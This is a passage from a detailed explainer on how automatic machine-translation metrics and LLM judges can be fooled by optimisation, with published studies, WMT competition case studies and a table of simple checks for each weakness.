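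A script compared the numbers in each source text with those in its translation. The researchers then checked the mismatches by hand, because some, such as "3 pm" becoming "15:00", are correct.

| Metric that chose the translation | Share of numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version trained on MQM ratings | 16.6% |

In several of these cases most of the 100 candidates had the right number, so agreement among them should have prevented the mistake. To find out why it didn't, Amrhein and Sennrich made small changes to good translations and measured how far the 2020 COMET score fell. When the sampled candidates served as references, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037 on average, changing a name by 0.068 and changing an ordinary noun by 0.232. With human references the drops were 0.068, 0.123 and 0.360,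 so poor candidates were not the cause. A wrong number lowered the score about a fifth as much as a wrong noun, although it can mislead a reader just as badly.

To teach COMET about such errors, the researchers retrained it with about 61,000 deliberately corrupted translations, roughly a tenth of its training data. Translations chosen with the retrained version had fewer wrong numbers and names, but for English into German they still had more of both than those chosen with BLEU or chrF++. The researchers suspect that the language model underlying COMET represents different numbers in much the same way, and that this is hard to undo with later training.

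Ordinary decoding, which outputs the most probable translation without using a metric, got more numbers right than any of the MBR methods. The metrics' failure to penalize number errors therefore does the most harm when a metric selects the output.

### One translation for every source text

Training can go further than selection and produce text that no sensible system would generate. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models to score highly on one metric at a time. The model generated 12 candidates for each source sentence, and training made the high-scoring ones more probable.

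The most striking failure involved BLEURT, a learned metric that compares the output with a reference without using the source. In English-to-German translation, the model's BLEURT score rose by 15 per cent while its BLEU score fell to zero. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German hotel review praising the location and the helpful staff, and for another 386 it produced a version that differed by one capital letter. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, and the review scored 0.83 against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you." and 0.87 against "123".

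BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed more crudely. The German-to-English model trained to score well on it often just repeated "Mallorca!". Yan and colleagues suggest a different cause for each failure. The translation model was trained on many hotel reviews, so it readily produced such sentences, and BLEURT did not penalise them. BARTScore's weakness may come from its design, because probability-based metrics tend to favour text that is easy to generate.

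Training on COMET did not collapse in this way. The COMET score rose by 13 per cent, and so did the score from UniTE, a related learned metric, while BLEU fell by 15 per cent, which might reflect freer wording or lower quality. Training on BLEURT and COMET together also prevented the collapse, and the model again produced a different output for almost every sentence. Yan and colleagues caution that their method exposes a flaw only when the other metrics do not share it.

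An organiser would immediately notice a thousand identical hotel reviews, but milder repetition is harder to spot, such as the kind Tencent had to penalise when it trained its 2025 model.

### Invented names and rare words

Training and reranking find only errors that a translation model is likely to make. *Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) used an evolutionary algorithm to search more widely. The researchers began with 40 machine translations of a Czech sentence into English and copied each one 50 times. Over 300 generations, the program favoured the translations that scored highest on a chosen metric, swapped the endings of some pairs, and replaced, added or deleted words at random. To look for flaws in the metric, the researchers let the program use an entire English word list and gave it the human reference where the metric needed one.

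They ran the search on 150 sentences and used UniTE as a held-out metric. A sentence counts in the last column below if its optimised score rose while its UniTE score fell.

| Optimised metric | Optimised score rose | UniTE also fell |
|---|---|---|
| COMET without a reference | 148 | 142 |
| BLEU | 150 | 113 |
| COMET with a reference | 128 | 57 |

Optimisation for reference-free COMET turned the correct translation "Model was killed by chef." into "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier". The metric tended to reward unusual words, superfluous adjectives and invented names. The version of COMET that uses a reference was much more resistant to this, although both versions had agreed with human ratings about equally well on normal translations. Agreement with human ratings on ordinary output is therefore a poor predictor of how a metric behaves under optimisation.

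The same holds for chrF. In another run, which used the reference and a bilingual dictionary, the search raised the average chrF score from 56.6 to 87.1, while UniTE fell from 0.30 to −0.08. So chrF may continue to agree well with human scores, as it did at WMT26, only as long as few teams optimise for it.

The counts are approximate because the sample was small and UniTE is itself an imperfect metric. Teams are unlikely to build their entries this way, since optimising 150 sentences took up to five days on one graphics card.

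### Empty, irrelevant and wrong-language output

A missing translation should score zero, but a learned metric has probably never seen one in training. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, took one online system's output from WMT's 2023 test data and replaced it with various kinds of useless text. COMET-22, which had access to a reference in the correct language, gave these average scores:

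| Submitted text | English into Russian | English into Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| Translation in the correct language | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Ukrainian instead of Russian, or the reverse | 0.797 | 0.807 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 | 0.540 |
| Fluent but unrelated sentences in the correct language | 0.463 | 0.472 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 | 0.329 |

A translation into Russian instead of Ukrainian lost only 0.025 points, though a Ukrainian reader would consider it a failure. CometKiwi is even less able to detect this error, because it receives no reference translation or other indication of the required language. This helps explain why Kanojia and colleagues, who used CometKiwi and MetricX for selection at WMT26, got fluent Russian where they needed Kazakh.

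An empty line occasionally outscored the real translation of the same sentence. This happened most often with CometKiwi from German into English, for 8 of 550 sentences. At that rate a team would gain almost nothing by leaving sentences blank, and an organiser can easily prevent any gain by giving every empty output a zero. Zouhar and colleagues recommend the same for output in the wrong language, along with a check by BLEU or chrF, which give such text very low scores.

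They also changed COMET scores without touching the translation. Knowing that human ratings had risen over time, they trained a version of COMET on translations labelled by year. Changing the label on a test set from 2019 to 2021 raised its score from 0.737 to 0.749. They suggest that a team might similarly mislabel medical text as news, though they did not test this. Running COMET-22 with compressed 8-bit numbers raised the English into German score from 0.822 to 0.852 and made its ranking of systems far less accurate. A score that a team computes itself therefore means little without the software version and settings.

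### Weaknesses that tests still find

Metric developers have known about most of these problems for years. *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) reported inconsistent scores for cases such as empty text and text in the wrong language, and noted that clearer instructions could fix some of them. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) returned to the same cases. Researchers also submitted challenge sets, collections of examples built to expose particular weaknesses, to the WMT25 competition for metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that these sets showed metrics still accept fluent but irrelevant text, behave erratically on very poor or unusual output, and have a systematic gender bias.

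Omissions and additions are a subtler problem, because the remaining text can be perfectly fluent. *AskQE* (2025) includes scores for sentences with one deliberate change, from xCOMET and MetricX without references. These are the results for English into Spanish, where a lower MetricX score is better:

| Change | xCOMET | MetricX |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless synonym | 0.882 | 3.33 |
| Addition that changes the meaning | 0.885 | 2.52 |
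| Omission | 0.870 | 3.46 |
| Altered meaning | 0.712 | 6.51 |

Both metrics penalized an altered meaning heavily, but they rated the harmful addition better than the harmless synonym and the omission only slightly worse than the synonym. Reranking by either metric could easily select a translation with added content over one with an unusual but correct word. The results for French were similar, but in Hindi both metrics rated the synonym clearly better than the addition and the omission.

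An omission is also awkward to report, because the output contains no words to mark. WMT26 had evaluation systems record it in a separate field as absent, minor or major. The conference programme, as given in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, also lists QEbreak, Maksim Silchenko's preregistered audit of how unequally metrics treat omissions and additions. Anyone can run a small version of such a test with the method in *XQ-MEval* (2026), which takes part of a good translation, deletes a phrase that carries important information, and leaves everything else alone. A useful metric should then give a clearly lower score.

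Some errors cannot be detected from the source text alone. English uses "you" where German requires a choice between the familiar "du" and the formal "Sie". A system that writes "du" throughout loses a distinction that German readers expect, but a reference-free metric compares the translation only with the English "you" and has little basis for deducting points. Thavarasa, Thevakumar and Sukumar make the general point in the title of their WMT26 paper, *Obligatory Slots*: without a reference, "dropping a distinction the source never made is free". A reference can reveal the mistake if its translator chose the right form.

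Other errors disappear before the metric scores the translation. A learned metric first splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, a step called tokenisation. If the vocabulary lacks a letter, the tokeniser may drop it or replace it with a generic unknown symbol. Two spellings that differ only in such letters then become identical, so the metric doesn't penalise the wrong one. Mishra, Sharma and Khetarpaul, who entered the metrics LIGATUR and AEGIS at WMT26, state in their paper's title that metrics "cannot judge what their tokeniser deletes". The risk is greatest for scripts that are rare in the metric's training data.

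Metrics can show gender bias even when the source makes the person's gender clear. For example, "The doctor finished her shift" calls for a feminine form of "doctor" in Spanish. *Watching the Watchers* used Google Translate output to compare pairs of sentences that differ only in the person's gender. QE metrics failed significantly more often to score the correct form above the incorrect one when the person was a woman. A system that always chose masculine forms would therefore lose fewer points than it should.

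### Biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge can follow instructions about numbers, names or omissions, but it has weaknesses that simpler metrics lack. One is position bias, which means favoring a translation because of its place in the prompt. The University of Amsterdam's team countered this by comparing every pair in both orders. If a judge always picks the first translation, each translation wins once and the votes cancel out. This removes the bias but doesn't show which translation is better, so many pairs end up tied if the judge's choice often changes with the order.

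A judge may also favour its own output. Deutsch, Dror and Roth argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that reference-free scoring amounts to using one text-generating model to evaluate another. On that view, a translation scores well when it resembles what the judge would have written, and a better one in a different style can score lower. The size of this effect in translation is unclear. In the preliminary WMT25 ranking, GPT-4.1's lead over Laniqo's small model was only about two points larger when GPT-4.1 was the judge than when Cohere's model was. This is consistent with self-preference, but two judges could easily differ by that much for other reasons.

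*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a judge that prompts GPT-4.1 mini separately about fluency, accuracy and consistency. For English into Ladin, a small language of northern Italy, the judge ranked GPT OSS 120B first and the human translation 15th, although GPT OSS 120B's average rank across all language pairs was 18.4. Both models come from OpenAI, so similarities between them might have influenced the ranking, but a judge that handles Ladin poorly could also have produced this order by chance.

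The human entries in the same ranking suggest that it may also be too lenient towards translations that stay close to the source. Some of these entries were post-edited, meaning that a person had corrected a machine translation, and others were translated from scratch. The post-edited entries had an average rank of 1.3, and those translated from scratch 13.3. Czech into German and Czech into Vietnamese had both kinds, and in each the post-edited translation came first and the other 15th.

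Kim and colleagues offer two explanations. The post-edited translations may be more polished, or the judge may accept wording that follows the source and penalise a human translator's freer choices. Only human judgments can show which is right. If it is the second, a team can gain rank by translating more literally than readers would like.

LLM judges also miss errors in long documents. FACET's consistency check looks for inconsistencies such as one person appearing under two names, but it found fewer than it was designed to catch, which its developers attribute to the model's unreliability over long texts. Judges sometimes deduct points for correct text, too. In pilot runs, FACET marked hesitations such as "um" in transcribed speech as errors, which would have favored systems that left them out. The developers then instructed the judge to ignore hesitations.

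### A check for each weakness

A short script or a second scoring run is enough to detect most of these weaknesses. The checks below raise false alarms, so a person should review what they flag before anyone loses rank. In Amrhein and Sennrich's study, for example, the script wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of all numbers.

| Weakness | Where it appears | Simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled word order | BLEU | Read a random sample of the output |
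| Wrong numbers | COMET | Extract the digits from source and output and compare them |
| Wrong names | COMET | Compare names with the reference or an approved list |
| Same output for many sources | BLEURT, BARTScore | Count duplicate lines and repeated phrases |
| Invented names and rare words | Reference-free COMET | Rescore with chrF and read the sentences with the largest disagreement |
| Empty output | COMET, CometKiwi | Set the score of every empty line to zero |
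| Wrong language | COMET, CometKiwi | Run a language identifier on every segment |
| Omissions and additions | xCOMET and MetricX without references | Flag unusual length ratios between source and output |
| Distinctions missing from the source | Reference-free metrics | Check forms of address against the reference or the wider document |
| Letters lost in tokenisation | Learned metrics | Convert the text to tokens and back, then look for missing characters |
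| Wrong gender | QE metrics | Score paired sentences that differ only in gender |
| Position bias | LLM judges that compare translations | Judge every pair in both orders |
| Preference for own output | LLM judges | Repeat the ranking with a judge from another developer |
| Leniency towards literal translation | LLM judges, possibly | Include a human translation written from scratch and compare its rank with human scores |
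| Inconsistent names across a document | LLM judges | List every rendering of each recurring name |

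## Testing whether a higher score means a better translation

Checks for known errors cannot catch a flaw that nobody has noticed yet. A more general test is to change one thing about a system, such as how it chooses its final output, and measure the effect in several ways that are unlikely to share the same errors.

### Four measurements of the same change

The test needs two versions of a system that translate the same texts and differ only in the optimisation. The tester scores both with the metric used in the optimisation, a related metric and a held-out metric from another family. People also judge both versions without knowing which is which. The tester then compares the gains across the three metrics and the human judgements.

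A metric related to the optimised one usually shares training data or an underlying language model with it, though this may not be clear from its name or format. Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Remedy-R*, describe a metric that writes an analysis before giving a score, as an LLM judge might. They trained it on MQM ratings from WMT's 2020 round, so it could share blind spots with older learned metrics. A high correlation between two metrics does not prove that they share blind spots, because metrics also agree when both are right.

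The gains can form several patterns:

| Optimised metric | Held-out metric | Human judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Better | Quality improved |
| Up | Down | Better | The held-out metric misses the improvement |
| Up | Flat or down | No better | The system overfitted to the optimised metric |
| Up | Up | No better | The metrics share a flaw |

All four have occurred in published experiments. Without human judges, researchers can't distinguish a flaw shared by the metrics from a real improvement, or overfitting from an improvement that the held-out metric misses.

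The tester should also try the held-out metric on output that is obviously bad, such as empty lines or text in the wrong language. Tan and colleagues' tests of their metric also included copies of the source and mixtures of languages. If a metric gives such text good scores, a good score for a reranked system is weak evidence that its translations are better. In the human evaluation, the same person should judge both versions of a passage, so that a difference in strictness between raters isn't mistaken for a difference in quality.

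### A gain that human raters confirmed

Optimising for a metric can produce a real improvement. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, drew 1,000 random translations from an English-to-German model for each sentence in a 2021 WMT test set. They chose among these using MBR decoding with various metrics, including YiSi, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning. The baseline was beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. Professional translators marked errors under MQM, where an average of 1 corresponds to one minor error per sentence and 5 to one major error.

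| Method | BLEURT, newer version | BLEU | Human error score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 71.6 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 70.5 | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | 71.4 | 34.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with YiSi | 71.6 | 34.2 | 2.45 |
| MBR with BLEURT, older version | 77.1 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, newer version | 79.0 | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | 75.6 | 31.5 | 0.39 |

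MBR decoding with either version of BLEURT produced significantly fewer errors than beam search. With the newer version, major errors from terms unsuited to the context fell from 151 to 98, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. Yet BLEU fell by almost nine points, so an organiser who used it as the held-out metric would have concluded that this system was overfitting.

The last row of the table shows that BLEU was unreliable here, because it also scored the human translation below beam search, although the human translation had far fewer errors. Scoring a second human translation is therefore a simple way to check a held-out metric, provided the translation is good. In the opposite direction, from German into English, the human translation contained critical errors, and raters placed it below every machine version. BLEURT-based decoding also had the lowest error scores in that direction,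 but the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant.

MBR decoding improved translation into German, but by less than BLEURT suggested. The newer version of BLEURT scored the human translation 4.0 points higher than beam search and the MBR output 7.4 points higher than beam search, which would make the machine better than the human. By the raters' error scores, MBR decoding closed only about a fifth of the gap between beam search and the human translation. Expressing each gain as a share of this gap makes metrics with different scales comparable.

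The same method made a weaker model's translations worse. With a model of 93 million parameters instead of 375 million, BLEURT rose from 69.7 to 70.5, but the professionals' average rating on a scale from 0 to 6 fell from 4.31 to 3.55. The larger model's rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. Freitag and colleagues conclude that MBR decoding needs good candidate translations.

QE reranking failed even with the larger model. Using two reference-free versions of COMET to choose from its 1,000 candidates lowered the rating from 4.47 to 4.05 with one version and 3.44 with the other. Some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source. Random sampling produces a few such candidates, and QE reranking, unlike MBR decoding, relies only on the metric's score to reject them. These results apply only to the combination of model, metric and selection method tested, so a team that changes any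 of the three has to test again.

### When several metrics were wrong together

In 2024, researchers ran a similar comparison on translations by Google's Gemini and got a different result. They tested translation from English into German, Hausa, Hindi, Malayalam and Swahili, and from Chinese into English. For each language pair, raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages, and the same rater judged every version of a given passage. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word.

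| Method | Human error score | Part due to accuracy errors |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 |
| QE reranking with MetricX | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| QE filtering, then MBR, both with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 |
| Ranks averaged over several metrics | 1.27 | 0.70 |
| QE filtering, then MBR, both with several metrics | 1.27 | 0.74 |

No method that relied on MetricX alone improved on greedy decoding, and QE reranking with MetricX was significantly worse. Yet the reranked output scored higher than greedy output on several versions of xCOMET and CometKiwi, learned metrics that were not used to select it. A team that checked its results with only one of these metrics would have reported that reranking worked.

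In one Chinese passage, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller replies that it has not but can go out in the afternoon. MBR decoding with MetricX or xCOMET chose a translation in which the seller says "they don't have it in stock yet". The sentence is fluent, but the stock shortage is invented. MetricX's predicted error fell from 0.66 for the greedy translation to 0.26 for this one. But CometKiwi dropped from 0.83 to 0.70 and COMET from 0.74 to 0.68, so combining the metrics might have ruled it out.

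The researchers suggest that greedy translations have become much better since the earlier experiments. MBR decoding may once have helped mainly by making clumsy output more fluent. Gemini's output was already fluent, so there was less to gain, while choosing translations by the metric still introduced accuracy errors. The accuracy scores in the table fit this explanation, and the researchers found no clear sign that unfamiliar kinds of text were to blame. However, the 2021 and 2024 experiments used different metrics and mostly different languages, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of better models.

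Decoding with several metrics recovered the benefit, lowering the human error score by about a sixth compared with greedy decoding, from 1.52 to 1.27. The gain also appeared on held-out metrics. For example, combinations without any xCOMET or CometKiwi model scored better on those two families than decoding with any single metric from outside them. For Chinese into English, however, averaging the ranks lowered the error score only from 2.56 to 2.49, which was not statistically significant.

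If a team applies this remedy by using every good metric to choose its output, its translations may well improve, but the organiser will have no good metric left to check them with.

### How one metric distorts the others

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examines how far the distortion spreads. It defines metric interference, or MINT, as using the same or related metrics to both build and evaluate a system. In one experiment, Tower-v2, a seven-billion-parameter translation model, produced 20 candidate Chinese translations of each English text, and MBR decoding with COMET chose one.

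COMET rose from 87.2 to 88.4 on a scale of 0 to 100, and CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX improved too. The word and character metrics got worse, with chrF falling from 43.2 to 39.8 and BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. Nobody judged these translations by hand, and the BLEURT experiment showed that BLEU can fall when translations improve, so the averages alone cannot show which metrics were right.

As a control, Pombal and colleagues replaced the small Tower-v2 model with a version ten times larger, an improvement that did not involve choosing translations by metric. chrF and COMET changed in the same direction for more than 70 per cent of the segments. With MBR decoding, the two metrics agreed on about 63 per cent, and for roughly a third of the segments COMET rose while chrF fell. Even where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost two points on average. When ordinary systems differ by that much, people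 prefer the higher-scoring one about 95 per cent of the time.

MBR decoding with BLEURT also shifted COMET scores relative to chrF, though less strongly, so COMET was not an independent check on a system that had used BLEURT. A large Tower-v2 system that had used COMET showed the same kind of shift relative to human scores in WMT's 2024 competition. Its COMET advantage over other systems was larger than the difference in human scores justified.

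A tester can use a plain change of model as a control. If two metrics move together under that change but diverge under reranking, the reranking deserves a closer look. Since the metrics disagree on a minority of segments, human judges can start by reading those to find out what went wrong. They still need a random sample to estimate the overall effect, because segments picked for disagreement are not typical.

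Filtering the training data usually caused less trouble than MBR decoding. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of the two-billion-parameter model Gemma on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of ten million, chosen either at random or by the highest scores on one QE metric. These are the results for English into German, where a lower MetricX score is better:

| How the training pairs were chosen | xCOMET | CometKiwi | MetricX | COMET | chrF |
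|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 61.2 | 65.8 | 6.65 | 69.3 | 50.8 |
| By xCOMET | 63.0 | 59.2 | 10.06 | 65.5 | 39.6 |
| By CometKiwi | 69.7 | 70.6 | 4.90 | 73.6 | 53.3 |
| By MetricX | 69.0 | 68.2 | 5.22 | 72.2 | 48.4 |

The first three metrics scored the translations without a reference. Filtering by xCOMET raised the xCOMET score slightly, but scores on the other four metrics in the table got much worse. A team that checked only xCOMET would have kept the filter. Filtering by CometKiwi improved scores on every metric, including chrF, which is much stronger evidence that the translations improved, although human judges would still have to confirm it.

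### Correcting an inflated score

If a team has used COMET to choose its output, an organiser might try to estimate what the COMET score would have been otherwise. Pombal and colleagues developed a method for this, MINTADJUST. Using translations that nobody chose by metric, it trains a random forest to predict COMET scores from chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. A random forest averages the predictions of many small decision trees. The method then replaces the COMET scores of the system that used COMET with the forest's predictions. If a translation has a COMET score of 0.90 but its other scores are typical of translations with 0.85, its adjusted score is about 0.85.

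The researchers tested the correction on eleven language pairs from WMT's 2024 competition, where Tower-v2 had used COMET for MBR decoding. They compared Tower-v2 with each rival and measured how well each scoring method matched the human verdict. For systems $i$ and $j$, the agreement is

$$1-\left|p^{h}_{ij}-p^{m}_{ij}\right|$$

Here $p^h_{ij}$ is the p-value from a test of whether system $i$ is better than system $j$ by human scores, and $p^m_{ij}$ is the p-value from the same test using the metric's scores. If they are 0.02 and 0.10, the agreement is $1 - |0.02 - 0.10| = 0.92$. Soft pairwise accuracy is the average agreement over pairs of systems, so a metric does well when its scores give about as much statistical confidence in each comparison as the human scores do. A perfect score is 1.

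| Scoring method | Tower-v2 against all rivals | Tower-v2 against three leading LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| MINTADJUST | 0.828 | 0.685 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| AutoRank, from the four other metrics | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

The correction made almost no difference against all rivals (0.8278 compared with 0.8277) and only a small one against the strongest. Replacing COMET with another learned metric did slightly worse than keeping it. chrF did far worse than all the others, although it was the least related to COMET. A held-out metric can therefore help to spot a suspicious gain and still be a bad choice for the ranking.

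Other versions of MINTADJUST reached up to 0.866 against all rivals. The best one used only metrics that need a reference and learned from the other competitors' translations. Part of that gain came from the choice of metrics, since AutoRank also rose to 0.834 with the same metrics. Pombal and colleagues found the best version by comparing several on the same data, so it might do less well in a new competition. The method also requires the organiser to know which metric a team used.

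### A worked example from WMT26

The substitute references that Kanojia and colleagues built for WMT26 had many of these problems. They covered 16 language pairs, ten of which had no human reference. Seven models produced 80,063 candidate translations, and a program chose the one with the best average rank under MetricX and CometKiwi for each of 3,277 documents. xCOMET only marked possible errors.

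A language identifier found the 145 wrong-language choices mentioned earlier. It flagged 154 translations, but nine of these were correct Indonesian that it had mistaken for Malay. Belarusian was the worst affected, with 63 of 198 translations flagged, followed by Kazakh, with 54 of 198.

In one case, a dialogue from an old film, the candidate that scored best on all three metrics was in fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. Its MetricX error was 1.65, compared with 2.58 for a good Kazakh candidate. Because it scored best on every metric, no reweighting of the three could have rejected it. Comparing the top three candidates with one another, as in MBR decoding, reduced the number of flagged documents only from 154 to 87, because some models had made the same mistake and so their outputs agreed.

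The researchers solved this with a penalty. They converted each MetricX score to a standard score $z$, meaning the number of standard deviations by which a candidate beat the average for its document. From this they subtracted three times the identifier's confidence $p$ that the text was in the wrong language:

$$F = z - 3p$$

The identifier classified the first candidate as Russian with full confidence, which lowered its score from a $z$ of 0.82 to −2.18. The Kazakh candidate's score stayed at 0.71, so it was selected. Across the whole set, the number of flagged documents fell to zero, and the average MetricX error fell slightly, from 4.07 to 4.01.

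Kanojia and colleagues had also compared the metrics with human scores for 37 systems from WMT25. MetricX matched the human ranking best. Its Kendall's tau was 0.29, while CometKiwi reached 0.17 and xCOMET only 0.12. The final program therefore relied on MetricX and used the others only for ties and repairs. Each step was sensible, but an agreement of 0.29 is low, and at that point they had evaluated the finished set only with the metrics that had helped to build it.

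The human evaluation came later and covered 2,292 of the documents. It included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the seven models, as separate competitors. The table compares average ESA scores on the same segments, grouped by the kind of model that supplied the chosen translation.

| Source of the chosen translation | Segments | Chosen translation | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | UvA-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
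| GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,912 | 81.4 | 82.8 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| Open models, mostly specialised for translation | 2,541 | 65.2 | 82.5 | 79.6 | 79.6 |

Translations chosen by metric from the two frontier models scored within about two points of the six strongest competitors, but those chosen from the open models scored 14 to 17 points below all six. Overall, the chosen translations averaged 75.9 and GPT-5.5's own entry averaged about 80.2, so choosing among seven models did worse than using GPT-5.5 throughout.

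The set still worked fairly well as a reference for ranking other systems. On segments that also had a human translation from scratch, chrF rankings of 30 systems agreed with human scores about equally well whether they were based on the chosen translations (Kendall's tau of 0.83) or the human reference (0.82). But a held-out metric loses some of its independence when the references come from a competing system. GPT-5.5 had supplied 23 per cent of the references, and across all 16 pairs it had the highest chrF score of any system but only the eighth-highest human score.

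### Other explanations for the gap

The table shows that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same in both groups, so the main cause is not that the open models won on documents that were harder to translate.

Many documents came with a video or screenshot, and the judges compared the translation with that rather than with the text, which was all the metrics used. Judging against the media lowered scores for all systems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average fell from 88.6 on text-only segments to 74.7 on segments with media, and the average for the chosen translations fell further, from 84.3 to 65.4. The split between models still appeared among spoken documents, all of which came from videos. Choices from the frontier models averaged 80.1 there, about level with Gemini's own entry, while choices from the open models averaged 52.5, about 25 points behind it.

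However, the models did not all receive the same information. TranslateGemma and HY-MT, Tencent's translation model, ran with their own short prompts. The other five received WMT26's instructions for each document and, in some runs, a caption describing the video or image. The judges saw the instructions and could mark departures from them as errors, so some of the gap may reflect missing instructions and context. Captions barely changed the MetricX scores of GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but MetricX takes only text as input, so it cannot measure whether a caption helped.

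Metric and human scores are also harder to compare for spoken documents, because the metrics scored one utterance at a time, about eight per document, while people judged each document as a whole. A translation could have plausible individual lines and still confuse who is speaking or what "it" refers to, which would lower the human score without affecting the metric score much.

Grouping documents by the winning model can also mislead. A weak model wins only when one of its candidates gets an unusually good score, and such a score is more likely to be a mistake. Tower-Plus, for example, averaged a MetricX error of 9.51 over all its candidates but 3.26 where it won.

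To reduce this problem, Kanojia and colleagues regrouped the documents by whether MetricX gave its best score to a frontier model or an open one, whichever the program finally chose. MetricX favoured an open model on 1,579 of the 2,292 documents. On those, the chosen translations averaged 69.8, compared with 80.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 78.2 for GPT-5.5. On the other 713, they averaged 83.1, compared with 84.3 and 82.9. The gap therefore remains after regrouping, although MetricX still determines the groups and people never scored most of the rejected candidates.

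Based on these checks, the program almost certainly passed over better translations. The checks do not show how much of the loss came from flaws in MetricX and how much from information it did not receive.

### Did training on the same metric cause it?

MetricX rated TranslateGemma best of the seven models. For each model, the table gives the average MetricX error across all its candidates, then the human score of the translations the program chose from that model.

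| Model | MetricX error, all candidates | Human score, chosen translations |
|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma | 4.63 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.11 | 80.9 |
| HY-MT | 5.40 | 52.8 |
| Tower-Plus | 9.51 | 63.9 |
| Aya | 12.53 | 67.1 |
| EuroLLM | 13.03 | 62.6 |

Google used MetricX both to select TranslateGemma's training data and as part of its reward, so overfitting is an obvious possible explanation for why the model scored higher on MetricX than GPT-5.5 and Gemini. Kanojia and colleagues mention such training only as a general risk and did not test for overfitting.

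The HY-MT results suggest that training with a MetricX reward is not the whole explanation. Tencent's report on HY-MT describes a reward from an LLM judge instead, yet people rated the HY-MT translations that the program chose just as poorly. TranslateGemma and HY-MT were also the two models that ran without the instructions, which could have hurt both. The human scores come from different documents for each model, so small differences between them mean little.

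A direct test would compare TranslateGemma with the same model before its reinforcement learning. Both versions would translate the same documents with the same instructions, and people would score all the output. If MetricX overrated the later version by more than the earlier one, the reinforcement learning would be the likely cause. If it overrated both equally, the cause would be MetricX itself or the kind of text.

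## Competitions in which automatic and human rankings disagreed

Competitions rarely allow a controlled test like that, because teams submit only their finished translations. When the automatic and human rankings disagree, the organisers must look for the cause in the scores and in what the teams disclose about their methods. Three disagreements are well enough documented to try this. The one in 2005 involved no gaming. In the other two, at WMT24 and WMT25, the top team in the automatic ranking had used metrics to train its system or choose its output.

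### NIST 2005: the best entry came sixth

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran yearly translation evaluations in the early 2000s, using both BLEU and human ratings. Two judges rated each English sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency, seeing only the translation. They then looked at a reference and rated adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's content the translation conveyed. In the 2005 Arabic-to-English evaluation, the entry the judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU.

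Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn analysed the case in their 2006 paper on BLEU by comparing seven entries. Six were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same parallel text, and most teams had tuned theirs for BLEU with Och's method. The judges preferred the seventh, which was partly human work. English speakers chose among machine translations of each Arabic phrase and then edited the result, without working from the Arabic.

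The table gives R², the share of the variation in human ratings that BLEU accounts for.

| Human rating | All seven entries | Without the human-assisted entry |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| Fluency | 0.002 | 0.742 |

BLEU therefore ranked the six similar systems fairly well but misranked the one that worked differently. The human editors had used their own wording, which earns little credit under BLEU. Tuning had probably also brought the other systems' output closer to wording that scores well on BLEU, which would have widened the gap in scores.

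Callison-Burch had written the system description for the misranked entry, so he had an interest in the outcome. But he and his colleagues found the same problem with a system that was not theirs. They compared Systran, a commercial translator based on hand-written rules, with a statistical system they had trained on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated translations of 300 French sentences, and Systran's ratings were far better than expected from its BLEU score.

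Nobody had gamed the 2005 ranking, and the error pushed the misranked entry down. A disagreement between the metric and the judges is therefore weak evidence of gaming without some knowledge of how the teams built their systems.

### WMT24: first in every language pair

The organisers of the General Machine Translation task first used AutoRank in 2024, when it averaged only two metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi. Unbabel-Tower70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from the translation company Unbabel, came first in all 11 language pairs in the preliminary automatic ranking.

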